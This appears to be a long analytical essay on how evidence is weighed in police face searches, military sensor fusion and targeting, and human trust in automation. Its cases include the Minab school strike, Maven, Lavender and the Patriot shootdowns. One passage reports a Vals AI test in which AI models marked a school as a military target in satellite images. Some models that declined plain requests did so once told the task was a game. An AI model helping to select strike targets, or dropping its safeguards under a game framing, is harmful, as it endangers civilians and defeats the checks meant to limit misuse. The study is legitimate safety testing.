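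An officer who compares the photographs can also be misled by a lookalike. In the Parks case, an officer who had seen the suspect thought the match looked like the man he remembered. Police did not wait for the results of DNA and fingerprint tests, which would have pointed to someone else. Those tests would have been independent of the face search, because looking like the offender does not make a person more likely to share the offender's fingerprints. Travel records, phone locations and work schedules are useful for the same reason.

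### The threshold of Britain's national database

Britain has better information about its software than most of the US cases provide, because the Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test it. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluates the Cognitec algorithm that searches the Police National Database. According to the Home Office, at the setting police used, the algorithm returned the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the test database. It also wrongly returned people from some demographic groups more often than others "in a limited set of circumstances".

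That phrase covers large differences. Gould, in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, quotes several of the laboratory's false positive rates, and Russell Webster's *Facial recognition technology in policing*, a summary of a parliamentary briefing, gives the rate for Black women:

| Group | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| Black women | 9.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% |
| People aged 21 to 29 | 5.2% |
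| People aged 41 to 76 | 0.1% |
| White men | 0% |

The groups overlap, and the rates depend on the threshold. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that, at certain settings, false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women, which would put the rate for white women at about 0.1%.

Suppose half of all searches are for someone who is in the database, and the system finds 99% of them. If the false positive rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return someone, then one in eleven searches that return someone for a Black woman would return only the wrong people, compared with one in 1,000 for a white woman. If only a fifth of the people sought are in the database, the share for Black women rises to 29%.

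The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates UK forces, learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. Wilding and Boffey obtained council documents showing that the change greatly reduced the bias. The higher threshold also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. The council reversed the decision after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Wilding and Boffey date the reversal to the month after the order, but Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* puts both the announcement to chief constables and the threshold's reduction in November 2024.

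The forces probably lost real leads. Even the 9.9% false positive rate for Black women is far smaller than the 42-percentage-point fall in possible matches, so false positives at the tested rates could explain only part of the drop. But the rates might be higher in a search of 19 million images than in the test, and the published figures do not separate correct leads from false ones. The test does show that the extra false matches from a lower threshold are spread unevenly. The police gain leads in all kinds of cases, while Black women, Asian men and young people face more of the risk of being investigated by mistake.

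The Home Office and the council refused to say what threshold was in use. CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, reports in *Facial recognition technology* (2026) that 74% of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match, a figure it credits to the policing inspectorate. If the figure is right, searches now return possible matches more often than they did before the threshold went up. A different mix of pictures could be one reason.

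The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, said it did not learn of the bias until late November 2025, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. It called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

### Alvi Choudhury and the 2026 inspection

As of November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches to the National Police Chiefs' Council. The case of Alvi Choudhury then became public. Thames Valley Police matched his picture in the database with security camera footage of a burglar in Milton Keynes and asked Hampshire police to arrest him. Choudhury lived in Southampton, more than 100 miles away, and had no convictions. His picture was in the database only because of an earlier wrongful arrest, and it was more than four years older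 than the burglary.

Choudhury spent almost ten hours in custody. When officers arrived to interview him, they quickly agreed that he was not the man in the footage. This account comes from his solicitor, Gould, who is suing the police. Two visual reviews by the police had failed to prevent the arrest. Choudhury belongs to two groups with high false positive rates, young people and Asian men, but a single case cannot show that the bias caused the match.

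In November 2026 HMICFRS, the policing inspectorate for England and Wales, published a report on police facial recognition searches, based partly on visits to seven forces and the National Crime Agency. Its press release, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, calls the searches a valuable tool when police use them appropriately. Inspectors found that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a possible match. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on the software, "which led to inappropriate investigative action".

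A Home Office survey published at the same time suggests a wider misunderstanding. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of officers were wrong or unsure about this, according to Biometric Update. Nearly two thirds could not recall any facial recognition training in the past year. The survey covered 779 database users, only 13% of those eligible, so the shares among all eligible users could differ. A similarity score is not a probability either, although Big Brother Watch called the result "a probability score" when it criticised officers for treating it as evidence.

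Inspectors could not establish with certainty whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. Poor records make that question hard to answer. Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their search records, but LBC reports that only two had audited the correct number and ten had audited more. Seven had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors without access to the database, and 22 had sent incomplete returns or none. The database also contained pictures that should have been deleted under existing rules, and each one increases the chance that the software will suggest an innocent person.

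### The case for searching

Face searches help police find offenders. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifications typically took minutes with the software and around fourteen days without it. Police there used it to arrest Craig Walters within 48 hours after he followed a woman off a bus and attacked her, and a court jailed him for life in 2021. Searches can also identify missing or dead people, and the inspectorate notes that they reduce the need to publish suspects' pictures in media appeals.

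These examples show that searches can work quickly, but not how often they lead to the right person. Inspectors found that forces generally could not demonstrate that the searches had improved their performance. The 2,878 New York arrests have the same limitation, because an arrest total does not show how many mistakes were made or how many suspects police would have found anyway.

Newer algorithms may also have much smaller demographic differences. NIST concluded in 2021 that the more accurate algorithms it had tested made so few errors that variations across sex and race were insignificant, but cautioned that cameras and conditions in real use could change the results. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police were using an old version of Cognitec's software, and that the company's later algorithms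 had improved in NIST's demographic tests.

Error rates can be low for every group and still differ greatly between groups. CaraComp, citing the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the best system in March 2025 wrongly matched West African women over 65 at 358 times its rate for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. If the men's false match rate were one in 100 million, the women's would be about one in 280,000, which is still low enough for a passport gate. But a search against 100,000 people from the same group would return an average of 0.001 false matches for the men and 0.36 for the women.

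The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from the French company Idemia to replace the Cognitec one, and says police can use it at settings with no significant demographic variation. That should reduce the number of false matches and spread the remaining ones more evenly across demographic groups. But a similarity score would still not be a probability, and an investigator could not use it to determine whether the offender is in the database. The Florida system that gave Dillon a score of 93% also ran on Idemia algorithms, though not necessarily the same version.

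## Combining sources, and how one error can look like many confirmations

The eyewitness in Robert Dillon's case added little to the face match, because police had built the line-up around that match. Armies combine many more sources than a detective does, including satellites, radars, intercepted calls and old intelligence files. Combining sources, which engineers call fusion, can turn several weak signs into a strong case, but it can also make a single mistake look well supported.

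### What a second source adds

Suppose that one building in 1,000 in a district is a military site. Software that examines satellite pictures flags a building, and a flag is 20 times as probable for a military site as for any other building. This likelihood ratio of 20 raises the probability that the building is military from 0.1% to about 2%. A radio receiver then picks up suspicious signals from the same building, also with a likelihood ratio of 20. If the two readings are independent:

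odds after both readings = (1 / 999) × 20 × 20 ≈ 0.40

That is a probability of about 29%. A third independent reading of the same strength would raise it to 89%.

Independence here means that, for a building of either kind, a flag from the first source does not change the chance of a flag from the second. In general, the second source contributes this ratio:

P(second flags | military, first flagged) / P(second flags | not military, first flagged)

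Suppose each source flags 80% of military sites and 4% of other buildings. If the same things fool both sources, the second will often repeat the first one's false alarms, and its flag will be worth less:

| Share of the first source's false alarms that the second repeats | Likelihood ratio of the second flag | Probability after both flags |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent) | 20 | 29% |
| 10% | 8 | 14% |
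| 25% | 3.2 | 6% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 3% |

If the second source copies the first, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays near 2%. An analyst who saw the same flag in three places and treated the three as independent readings would believe the building was 89% likely to be military.

A second source can also count against the first. If the radio receiver detects nothing, the ratio is 0.20 / 0.96, or about 0.2, and the probability falls from 2% to 0.4%. This only works if someone checks the receiver and treats the lack of a signal as evidence.

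### Three nuclear false alarms

Missile warning is the classic use of this reasoning. The United States looks for agreement between two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, a rule known as dual phenomenology. Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and ground radars later detect the missiles. Sunlight can fool a heat sensor and birds can confuse a radar, but a single cause is unlikely to fool both.

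On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command (NORAD), Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon all showed a massive Soviet attack. Software that simulated such an attack for tests and training had got into the live warning computer. All three command posts were receiving the picture from one place, so their agreement was not independent confirmation, although it could look like it. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly and learned that neither kind of sensor had detected a launch.

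In June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another alarm. The warning system constantly sent test messages to the command posts, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos. Strategic Air Command's screens showed two missiles and then many more, and bomber crews started their engines. Other command posts had different numbers or none, and the sensors had again detected no missiles.

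In the third alarm, on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, and that ground radar had not confirmed any. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds looked like rocket engines to the satellite. If so, all five reports had the same cause, and the last four added little evidence to the first.

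In the two American cases the sensors worked properly, and the error arose between them and the screens. A rule that two sensors must agree would not have helped if officers had checked for agreement on the same faulty displays. Data from each source has to reach the person who decides by a separate path.

Requiring two sensors to agree also makes it more likely that a real attack will be missed. If each sensor independently detects 80% of attacks, both will detect only 64%. Waiting for agreement also takes time, because radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. Petrov had to make his report before radar could have shown whether the attack was real.

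### How independence is lost

Two detectors from different companies can make the same mistakes if they learned from the same pictures. Networks trained on the MSTAR radar images could identify a vehicle from the ground around it, so a second network trained on those images might well confirm the first one's error. Averaging several networks that shared one encoder did not correct their overconfidence under cloud cover.

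An error can spread further through labels when an analyst classifies a building once and other people copy the classification into maps, target lists and training data. Responsible Statecraft reports that Laurie Blank of Emory University uses the term "temporal accountability collapse" for classification errors that enter a model during training, years before a strike. Heidy Khlaaf, who studies the safety of military AI, told Democracy Now! that targeting systems "build off of each other and feed into one another". When one system's output becomes another's input, the two may agree only because the second received the first one's answer.

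People can also create false agreement by searching for support for a conclusion they have already reached. Suppose an analyst suspects a building and checks 20 kinds of record, each of which shows a suspicious link for 30% of military sites and 5% of ordinary buildings. A link in one record chosen beforehand would have a likelihood ratio of 6. But a search of all 20 would find at least one link for 64% of ordinary buildings and nearly every military site, so finding a link this way has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6.

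An analyst who reports only the link, and not the 19 unsuccessful searches, makes evidence against a military site look like evidence for one. If the records are independent, exactly one link among 20 is about 55 times as probable for an ordinary building as for a military site.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, reports that a preliminary US military inquiry found American forces likely responsible.

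The reported death tolls differ. Fakti.bg's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175* gives the Iranian authorities' figure of 175, including 168 schoolgirls. Amnesty International reported 156 deaths, 120 of them children, using Iranian data that nobody could independently verify, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare*. Just Security counts at least 165. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, gives more than 150, including at least 123 children.

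The school building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. According to Just Security, between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the building and the base, three public entrances opened, and a sports field was painted on the asphalt. The walls were blue and pink, and the school had been online for years. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's target data still labelled the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, reportedly used that label to set the missiles' coordinates without checking whether it was current.

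NDTV reports that some American analysts noticed the changes and recorded remarks about them in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main database that informs targeting. The warning existed for almost seven years without reaching the people who chose the targets.

The New York Times, as cited by NDTV, reported that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. That imagery would date from about 2019, but Bloomberg found that the separating walls were complete by 2017 and that a 2018 picture showed a football pitch and play markings. The officials' imagery may have been older than reported or too coarse to show the markings, or the officials may have seen a walled compound and not questioned the label.

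The later steps could easily look like confirmations. The building was in the database, then on a target list, and then in a plan that went through review. US doctrine places a military lawyer in the targeting process, but Just Security points out that a legal review using the same outdated data would not have exposed the error. A check that assumes the label is correct has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it adds no evidence for the label, however many people carry it out.

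One source outside that chain might have been enough. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the label is right for 99 buildings in 100, and that painted play areas and public entrances are 1,000 times as likely at a school as at a military building. A recent picture showing them would cut the chance that the building was military from 99% to about 9%. This is why a single independent look is more useful than many approvals of the same file.

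Outdated records have caused such errors before. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an old map. The number of targets in Iran made mistakes more likely. US forces struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days. If only one label in 1,000 had been wrong, about 13 of those targets would have been misidentified.

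### How much of the blame belongs to Maven

The Maven Smart System, a platform made by the US company Palantir, brought the targeting information together. It is distinct from Project Maven's image recognition. According to Klare, it combines radar signals, satellite and drone pictures, intercepted communications and other data into one view of the battlefield. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it replaced "eight or nine systems" and let commanders go from identifying a target to attacking it on one screen.

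A single screen saves time, but it can hide how many separate sources support a symbol on the map. An officer who has to consult nine systems may notice that two of them disagree. In Minab, however, part of the problem was too little fusion. If somebody had connected the 2019 remarks to the main database, the software could have displayed them beside the label.

More than two dozen current and former US officials, speaking anonymously to Bloomberg, blamed old intelligence, a rushed schedule, cuts to the teams that protect civilians and too much reliance on AI. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

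According to Klare, the New York Times had already reported in March that other officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause of the strike, which they called "human error in wartime". In O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), former officials say that AI systems largely performed as programmed and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* stresses that no available reporting shows that an AI system decided on its own to attack a school.

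These accounts are more compatible than they sound, because in all of them people applied the wrong label before the war. It is unclear whether Maven made the label more convincing. Just Security raises the possibility that such a system "laundered" the label by giving it "a false aura of analytical confidence". If staff believed the software checked for outdated intelligence when it did not, they would have counted a check that never happened. Bloomberg's evidence supports this explanation, but it comes from unnamed people describing an inquiry that the Pentagon has not published.

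A source told Bloomberg that after the strike, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers might miss. That suggests such a check was technically possible, though not that anyone had asked the company for it beforehand. Much would depend on whether Maven showed users the date of the label, and on whose job it was to check it.

News coverage of the finding about overreliance on AI has the same problem. NDTV, Hindustan Times, The New Indian Express and Fakti.bg all report the finding, but they all take it from Bloomberg, so their repetition adds almost nothing to the probability that it is true.

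### Current models and pictures of the same site

A recent picture should have exposed the error in Minab, but that depends on who or what examines it. Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov gave general-purpose AI models real satellite images of the site for *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), a study by Vals AI, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models. The study mainly tested whether the models would refuse to help with targeting.

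The images were from 2024 and 2025 and showed the wall between the school and the military compound. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, the researchers asked each model to mark military targets with coordinates or boxes, sometimes with a limit of three. They counted the school as marked if a box covered the building or a point fell inside its outline.

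Each model had 32 trials. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* gives these results:

| Model | School marked, plain request | School marked, model told it was a game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 22 of 32 (69%) | 23 of 32 (72%) |
| Three OpenAI models | 0 of 32 each | 9, 11 and 13 of 32 (28% to 41%) |

NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Opus 5.5 marked the school more than twice as often as any model from another company in response to plain requests.

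The scores combine a model's willingness to mark targets with its ability to tell a school from a barracks. A model that refuses every request never marks a school, even if it cannot recognise one. Anthropic's older Opus 4.5 marked at least one target in only 6% of satellite responses, compared with 92% for Opus 5.5, so it could have marked the school in at most 6%. The OpenAI models' scores of zero may also reflect caution more than better recognition, since all three marked the school once they believed they were playing a game. A fairer test of recognition would count only the responses in which a model marked something, and compare how often it marked the school with how often it marked the real military buildings beside it.

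Thirty-two trials on one site are also weak evidence about other schools. They show that Opus 5.5 repeats this error most of the time. If an army asked it 32 times and took the majority answer, 22 of the answers would favor bombing a school, and all of them would come from the same model assessing the same site.

The result matters for anyone who wants to use such a model as an independent check on an old database. Suppose the model marks as military 90% of real military buildings on a base and 69% of schools next to one. A mark would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. Vals AI did not give the model an outdated label, but a building's position beside a base may mislead a model in much the same way as the building's history misled the database, so the two could agree for related reasons.

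The Vals AI test does not show that AI selected the school in February. Klare writes that Anthropic's Claude became part of Maven in late 2024, but the simulations are not evidence that Claude had any role in the strike. Vals AI says it did not specifically evaluate targeting accuracy or performance in real US military workflows. The test also left out legal checks and human oversight, and Vals AI had no access to the models made for government use.

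Anthropic called the results unacceptable and said the examples in the report were "very clearly" against its rules. A spokesperson said the evaluation assesses Claude's image recognition, not its competence or involvement in any real military operation, and that today's leading AI systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. The company says it bans users who do this and began work on further safeguards before the report appeared. Its response mainly addresses misuse and does not establish how well the model can tell a school from a military building when an authorised user asks.

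### Maven and civilian harm in Somalia

One case like Minab cannot show whether AI makes strikes more or less accurate overall. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, examines Somalia, where Project Maven's image recognition arrived in December 2017. It reports that civilian harm increased after AI was introduced, and finds no evidence that the technology reduced it.

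The second finding is the stronger one. Advocates of military AI often claim that it protects civilians by making strikes more precise, and they need evidence for that. But a rise in harm after December 2017 does not mean that Maven caused it, because the air campaign changed at about the same time. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 US strikes in Somalia during Barack Obama's eight years as president (6 a year) and 219 in Donald Trump's first four (about 55 a year). If the average harm per strike had stayed the same, harm per year would have risen ninefold.

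The rules for strikes also changed in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, when Trump loosened the restrictions in parts of Somalia. A separate investigation of US air operations in four countries linked the civilian toll to the rules for authorising strikes and the harm that commanders may accept, according to Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*. To isolate Maven's effect, an analyst would need to compare strikes that used it with similar strikes that did not, made under the same rules in the same period. Nobody outside the US government can do this, because the number of strikes that Maven assisted is classified.

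Even the number of victims is disputed. US Africa Command acknowledges six civilian deaths in Somalia, whereas Airwars lists 103 incidents that may have killed up to 170 civilians, according to Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*. The two organizations use different standards of proof. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes* explains that the command accepts responsibility only if the evidence shows it was more likely than not responsible, and that it has sometimes acknowledged harm after first denying it. The command's count will miss deaths in places investigators cannot reach, and Airwars' upper figure may include people killed by other forces.

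Shabibi also describes one strike in which Maven's role is known. In October 2019, US special forces raided the hiding place of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who says they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

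The detection in Barisha correctly identified a vehicle but could not show who was inside. A second camera or a radar would have confirmed the vehicle again without adding evidence that the men in it were fighters. Independent sensors help only if they measure something relevant to the question, which in this case was whether the people were a threat.

### Lavender

Lavender, an Israeli system, reportedly classified people instead of buildings. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published accounts by six Israeli intelligence officers, who said the system rated Gaza residents by their resemblance to known militants and had marked as many as 37,000 as suspects early in the war. A sample check had found that about 10% of the marks were wrong. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

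Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm the target was male. This check adds some information because it removes women from the list, but if most of the people marked by mistake were men, it would leave most of the errors in place. One source said the training data included civil defence workers labelled "Hamas operative". A model trained on that label could flag other civil defence workers, and a reviewer who used the same definition would approve the result.

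The Israeli army denied that it uses an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must examine each target independently.

Later writing has not settled the dispute. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* states that operators in Gaza spent "mere seconds" verifying targets, but this claim probably comes from the same six officers. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) notes that the organisation has documented Israel's use of automated military tools, which is stronger evidence that such tools exist than of any particular error rate. The six officers were well placed to know, and their accounts agreed on important points, but they were anonymous and outsiders cannot check the sample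 behind the 10% figure.

The disagreement is over whether reviewers used any evidence that had not already gone into the list. The army could help resolve it by publishing how many of Lavender's names its analysts rejected and why. If about one name in ten was wrong and the analysts rejected almost none, their review was not independent in any useful sense.

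## How operators come to trust or ignore an alarm

Operators have to decide how far to rely on software whose workings they cannot see and whose errors they may never hear about. Some may trust it too much, such as an analyst who approves almost every name on a machine's list. Too little trust may be the problem for a guard who dismisses every alert from a gun camera, even though nearly all the alerts are false.

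### Trust that fits the machine

Lee and See's 2004 research review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust.

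Overtrust can lead to misuse, in which people rely on a system when they should not. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust can lead to disuse, in which people reject a system that could help them, as some paper mill operators did with automated controllers. Trust alone does not determine whether people rely on a system, because an officer with ten seconds to decide may follow a display that he doubts.

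A person's trust in a system can also be about right on average but too high or too low in a particular case. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for how well someone's trust distinguishes between a system's functions. An air defence crew may have good reason to trust a radar's software when it reports a ballistic missile high above them, but much less reason when it classifies a low-flying object among hundreds of friendly aircraft.

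### Acting on alarms and relaxing during silence

Researchers distinguish compliance (acting on an alarm) from reliance (getting on with other work while the system is silent). In principle, compliance should depend on the share of alarms that are correct, and reliance on the share of silences that are correct. These shares can differ greatly. In corridors where one scene in 100,000 contains a gun, only about one in 5,600 of the gun detector's alerts is correct, but all except about one in 950,000 of its silences are correct.

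Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested how each kind of error affects people. They gave 32 students two tasks at once. The students used a joystick to keep track of a moving target, and also had to press a key when a hard-to-read gauge left its permitted range. The gauge did so in half of the 80 trials. Some students had no help, and the others had a spoken alarm that was perfect or made one kind of error:

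| Alarm | Correct alarms | False alarms | Misses | Students' d′ on the gauge | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 2.04 | 1.91 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 2.61 | 0.88 s |

Both flawed alarms were right in 60% of trials, but the one prone to false alarms hurt performance more. Students using it were worse at detecting gauge failures than students with no alarm. Even when the alarm was correct, they took 1.69 seconds to respond, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with the perfect alarm, probably because they checked the gauge first. They still accepted 35% of the false alarms.

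Misses had no measurable effect on compliance. When the miss-prone alarm sounded, students responded as fast as those with the perfect alarm. They did not rely on its silence, and they caught 95% of the failures it missed, though this made their tracking somewhat worse.

False alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance, so the two habits were not independent. The alarm prone to false alarms never missed a failure, so students could have ignored the gauge whenever the alarm was silent. But their tracking during those silences was worse than with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. Other experiments have found that misses can also reduce compliance a little.

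Interruption may explain part of the difference, because one flawed alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials and the other in only eight. Dixon and colleagues offer this as one of three possible explanations. Each group also had only about eight students, who knew in advance which kind of error to expect. A school guard may work for years without seeing a real gun on the screen.

### Alarm fatigue

People who have heard many false alarms tend to respond more slowly or less often, an effect known as alarm fatigue or crying wolf. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described laboratory studies of it in his book *Cry Wolf* (1984). When he warned volunteers of an electric shock, cancelled the threat and later warned them again, their physical signs of fear were weaker the second time. This shows that even one false alarm can make a warning less credible, but the volunteers could do little except wait,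 so the studies are limited evidence of how false alarms affect what people do.

In 1995, James Bliss and colleagues measured how people responded to alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine people in ten matched their response rate roughly to the share of alarms that were true. This habit, called probability matching, is a poor strategy if the alarms all look alike. When a quarter of alarms are true and a miss does 100 times as much harm as responding to a false alarm, the best policy is to respond to all of them, because someone who responds to a quarter will ignore three quarters of the real emergencies.

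Alarm fatigue is sometimes rational, but it can easily go too far. A guard may correctly learn that alerts from one badly placed camera are worthless, but applying that lesson to every camera is harmful.

### The rare-target effect

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when no alarm is involved. For *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked 12 observers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures, somewhat like X-rays of baggage. The observers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

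Someone who reviews gun alerts has a similar task, because few of the alerts show a gun. If a detector flags 90% of guns and its reviewer wrongly cancels 30% of the correct alerts, the whole system catches only 63% of guns. A buyer who tested only the software would miss this loss.

The size of the effect outside the laboratory remains uncertain. In 2007 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that many misses disappeared when observers could correct their previous answer, so some of them were hasty key presses rather than failures to see. Wolfe's group replied with a task closer to baggage screening, in which the effect persisted even when observers could correct their answers. Their observers had mostly become less willing to report a target (a shift in threshold, in signal detection theory) rather than less able to distinguish one.

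### Face examiners and the algorithm's answer

An algorithm's answer can shift a reviewer's threshold in the same way. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar the faces in each pair were. Some pairs came with a same-or-different judgment attributed to a computer or another person.

The label moved the volunteers' ratings by a full step on the scale. Labels from a computer and from a person had the same effect, although the volunteers said they trusted people less at this task. The volunteers remained just as able to tell matching pairs of faces from non-matching ones, but they needed less evidence to agree with the label.

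Suppose a reviewer has a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and, without a label, approves 84% of true matches and 16% of false ones. If a "same person" label lowers the reviewer's threshold by half a standard deviation, the reviewer approves 93% of true matches and 31% of false ones. False approvals nearly double, and the likelihood ratio of an approval falls from about 5 to 3. Since the labels come from the algorithm, the extra false approvals are all pairs that the algorithm also got wrong.

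People often make mistakes when they check the lists of possible matches that face recognition software produces. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), David White and colleagues showed people a photograph with a list of eight similar faces, as a passport office's software would. Students gave the wrong answer more than half the time, and passport staff who used such software at work did no better. Specialist examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate than both groups.

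People and algorithms can still work well together. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues reported in 2018 that averaging a forensic examiner's rating with a leading algorithm's score gave better results than averaging two examiners' ratings. The examiners judged the pairs without seeing the algorithm's score, and they had far more time than most police officers would spend on a candidate list. The result supports combining separate judgements, but it is little evidence of how well a reviewer performs after seeing the software's answer.

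### Who follows the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for it. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after receiving advice described as coming from a human analyst or an AI system.

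People with the least experience with AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little about it were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people with the most knowledge. The difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be also mattered.

The study's sample is unusually large and varied, but no participant was operating a weapon, and wrong answers had no serious consequences. The study is therefore better evidence of how attitudes vary across a population than of how often a trained crew would fire. It still raises the concern that a short introductory course could lead wary soldiers to overtrust a system if the course teaches what the system can do but not how it fails.

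### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. An American pilot also mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined all three incidents. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's study of the human factors involved.

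Patriot has two operating modes: semi-automatic, in which it fires only if an operator authorises it, and automatic, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that the automatic mode's engagement logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting at nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft fly. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where tracks are more ambiguous and misidentification is more likely.

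The Army initially advised Patriot crews not to use automatic mode. It changed that advice after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews needed the mode's speed to engage Iraqi Scud missiles. The Army came out of the war very confident in the system, and then reduced its crews' training and level of experience.

Tests had shown that the Patriot missile system's software sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that operator training and battle procedures did not reflect these findings. Crews practised fixed drills and learned from the prevailing culture to react quickly and trust the system without question.

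The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Patriot batteries had permission to defend themselves against such missiles, and the crew let the engagement go ahead.

Commanders then tried to add a pause by having batteries leave the system in automatic mode but keep the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. When the system later reported a ballistic missile, a battalion officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The reported missile was a false track created by electromagnetic interference, and the interceptor, searching for a target with its own seeker, found the F/A-18.

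An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thinks the board judged him in hindsight. He thinks the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, and that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, amid about 41,000 coalition flights, and put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. With about 60 batteries monitoring the sky, the opportunities for a mistake ran into the millions, so some accident was likely. US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, which is one in 20,500 flights but 18% of the batteries' 11 engagements.

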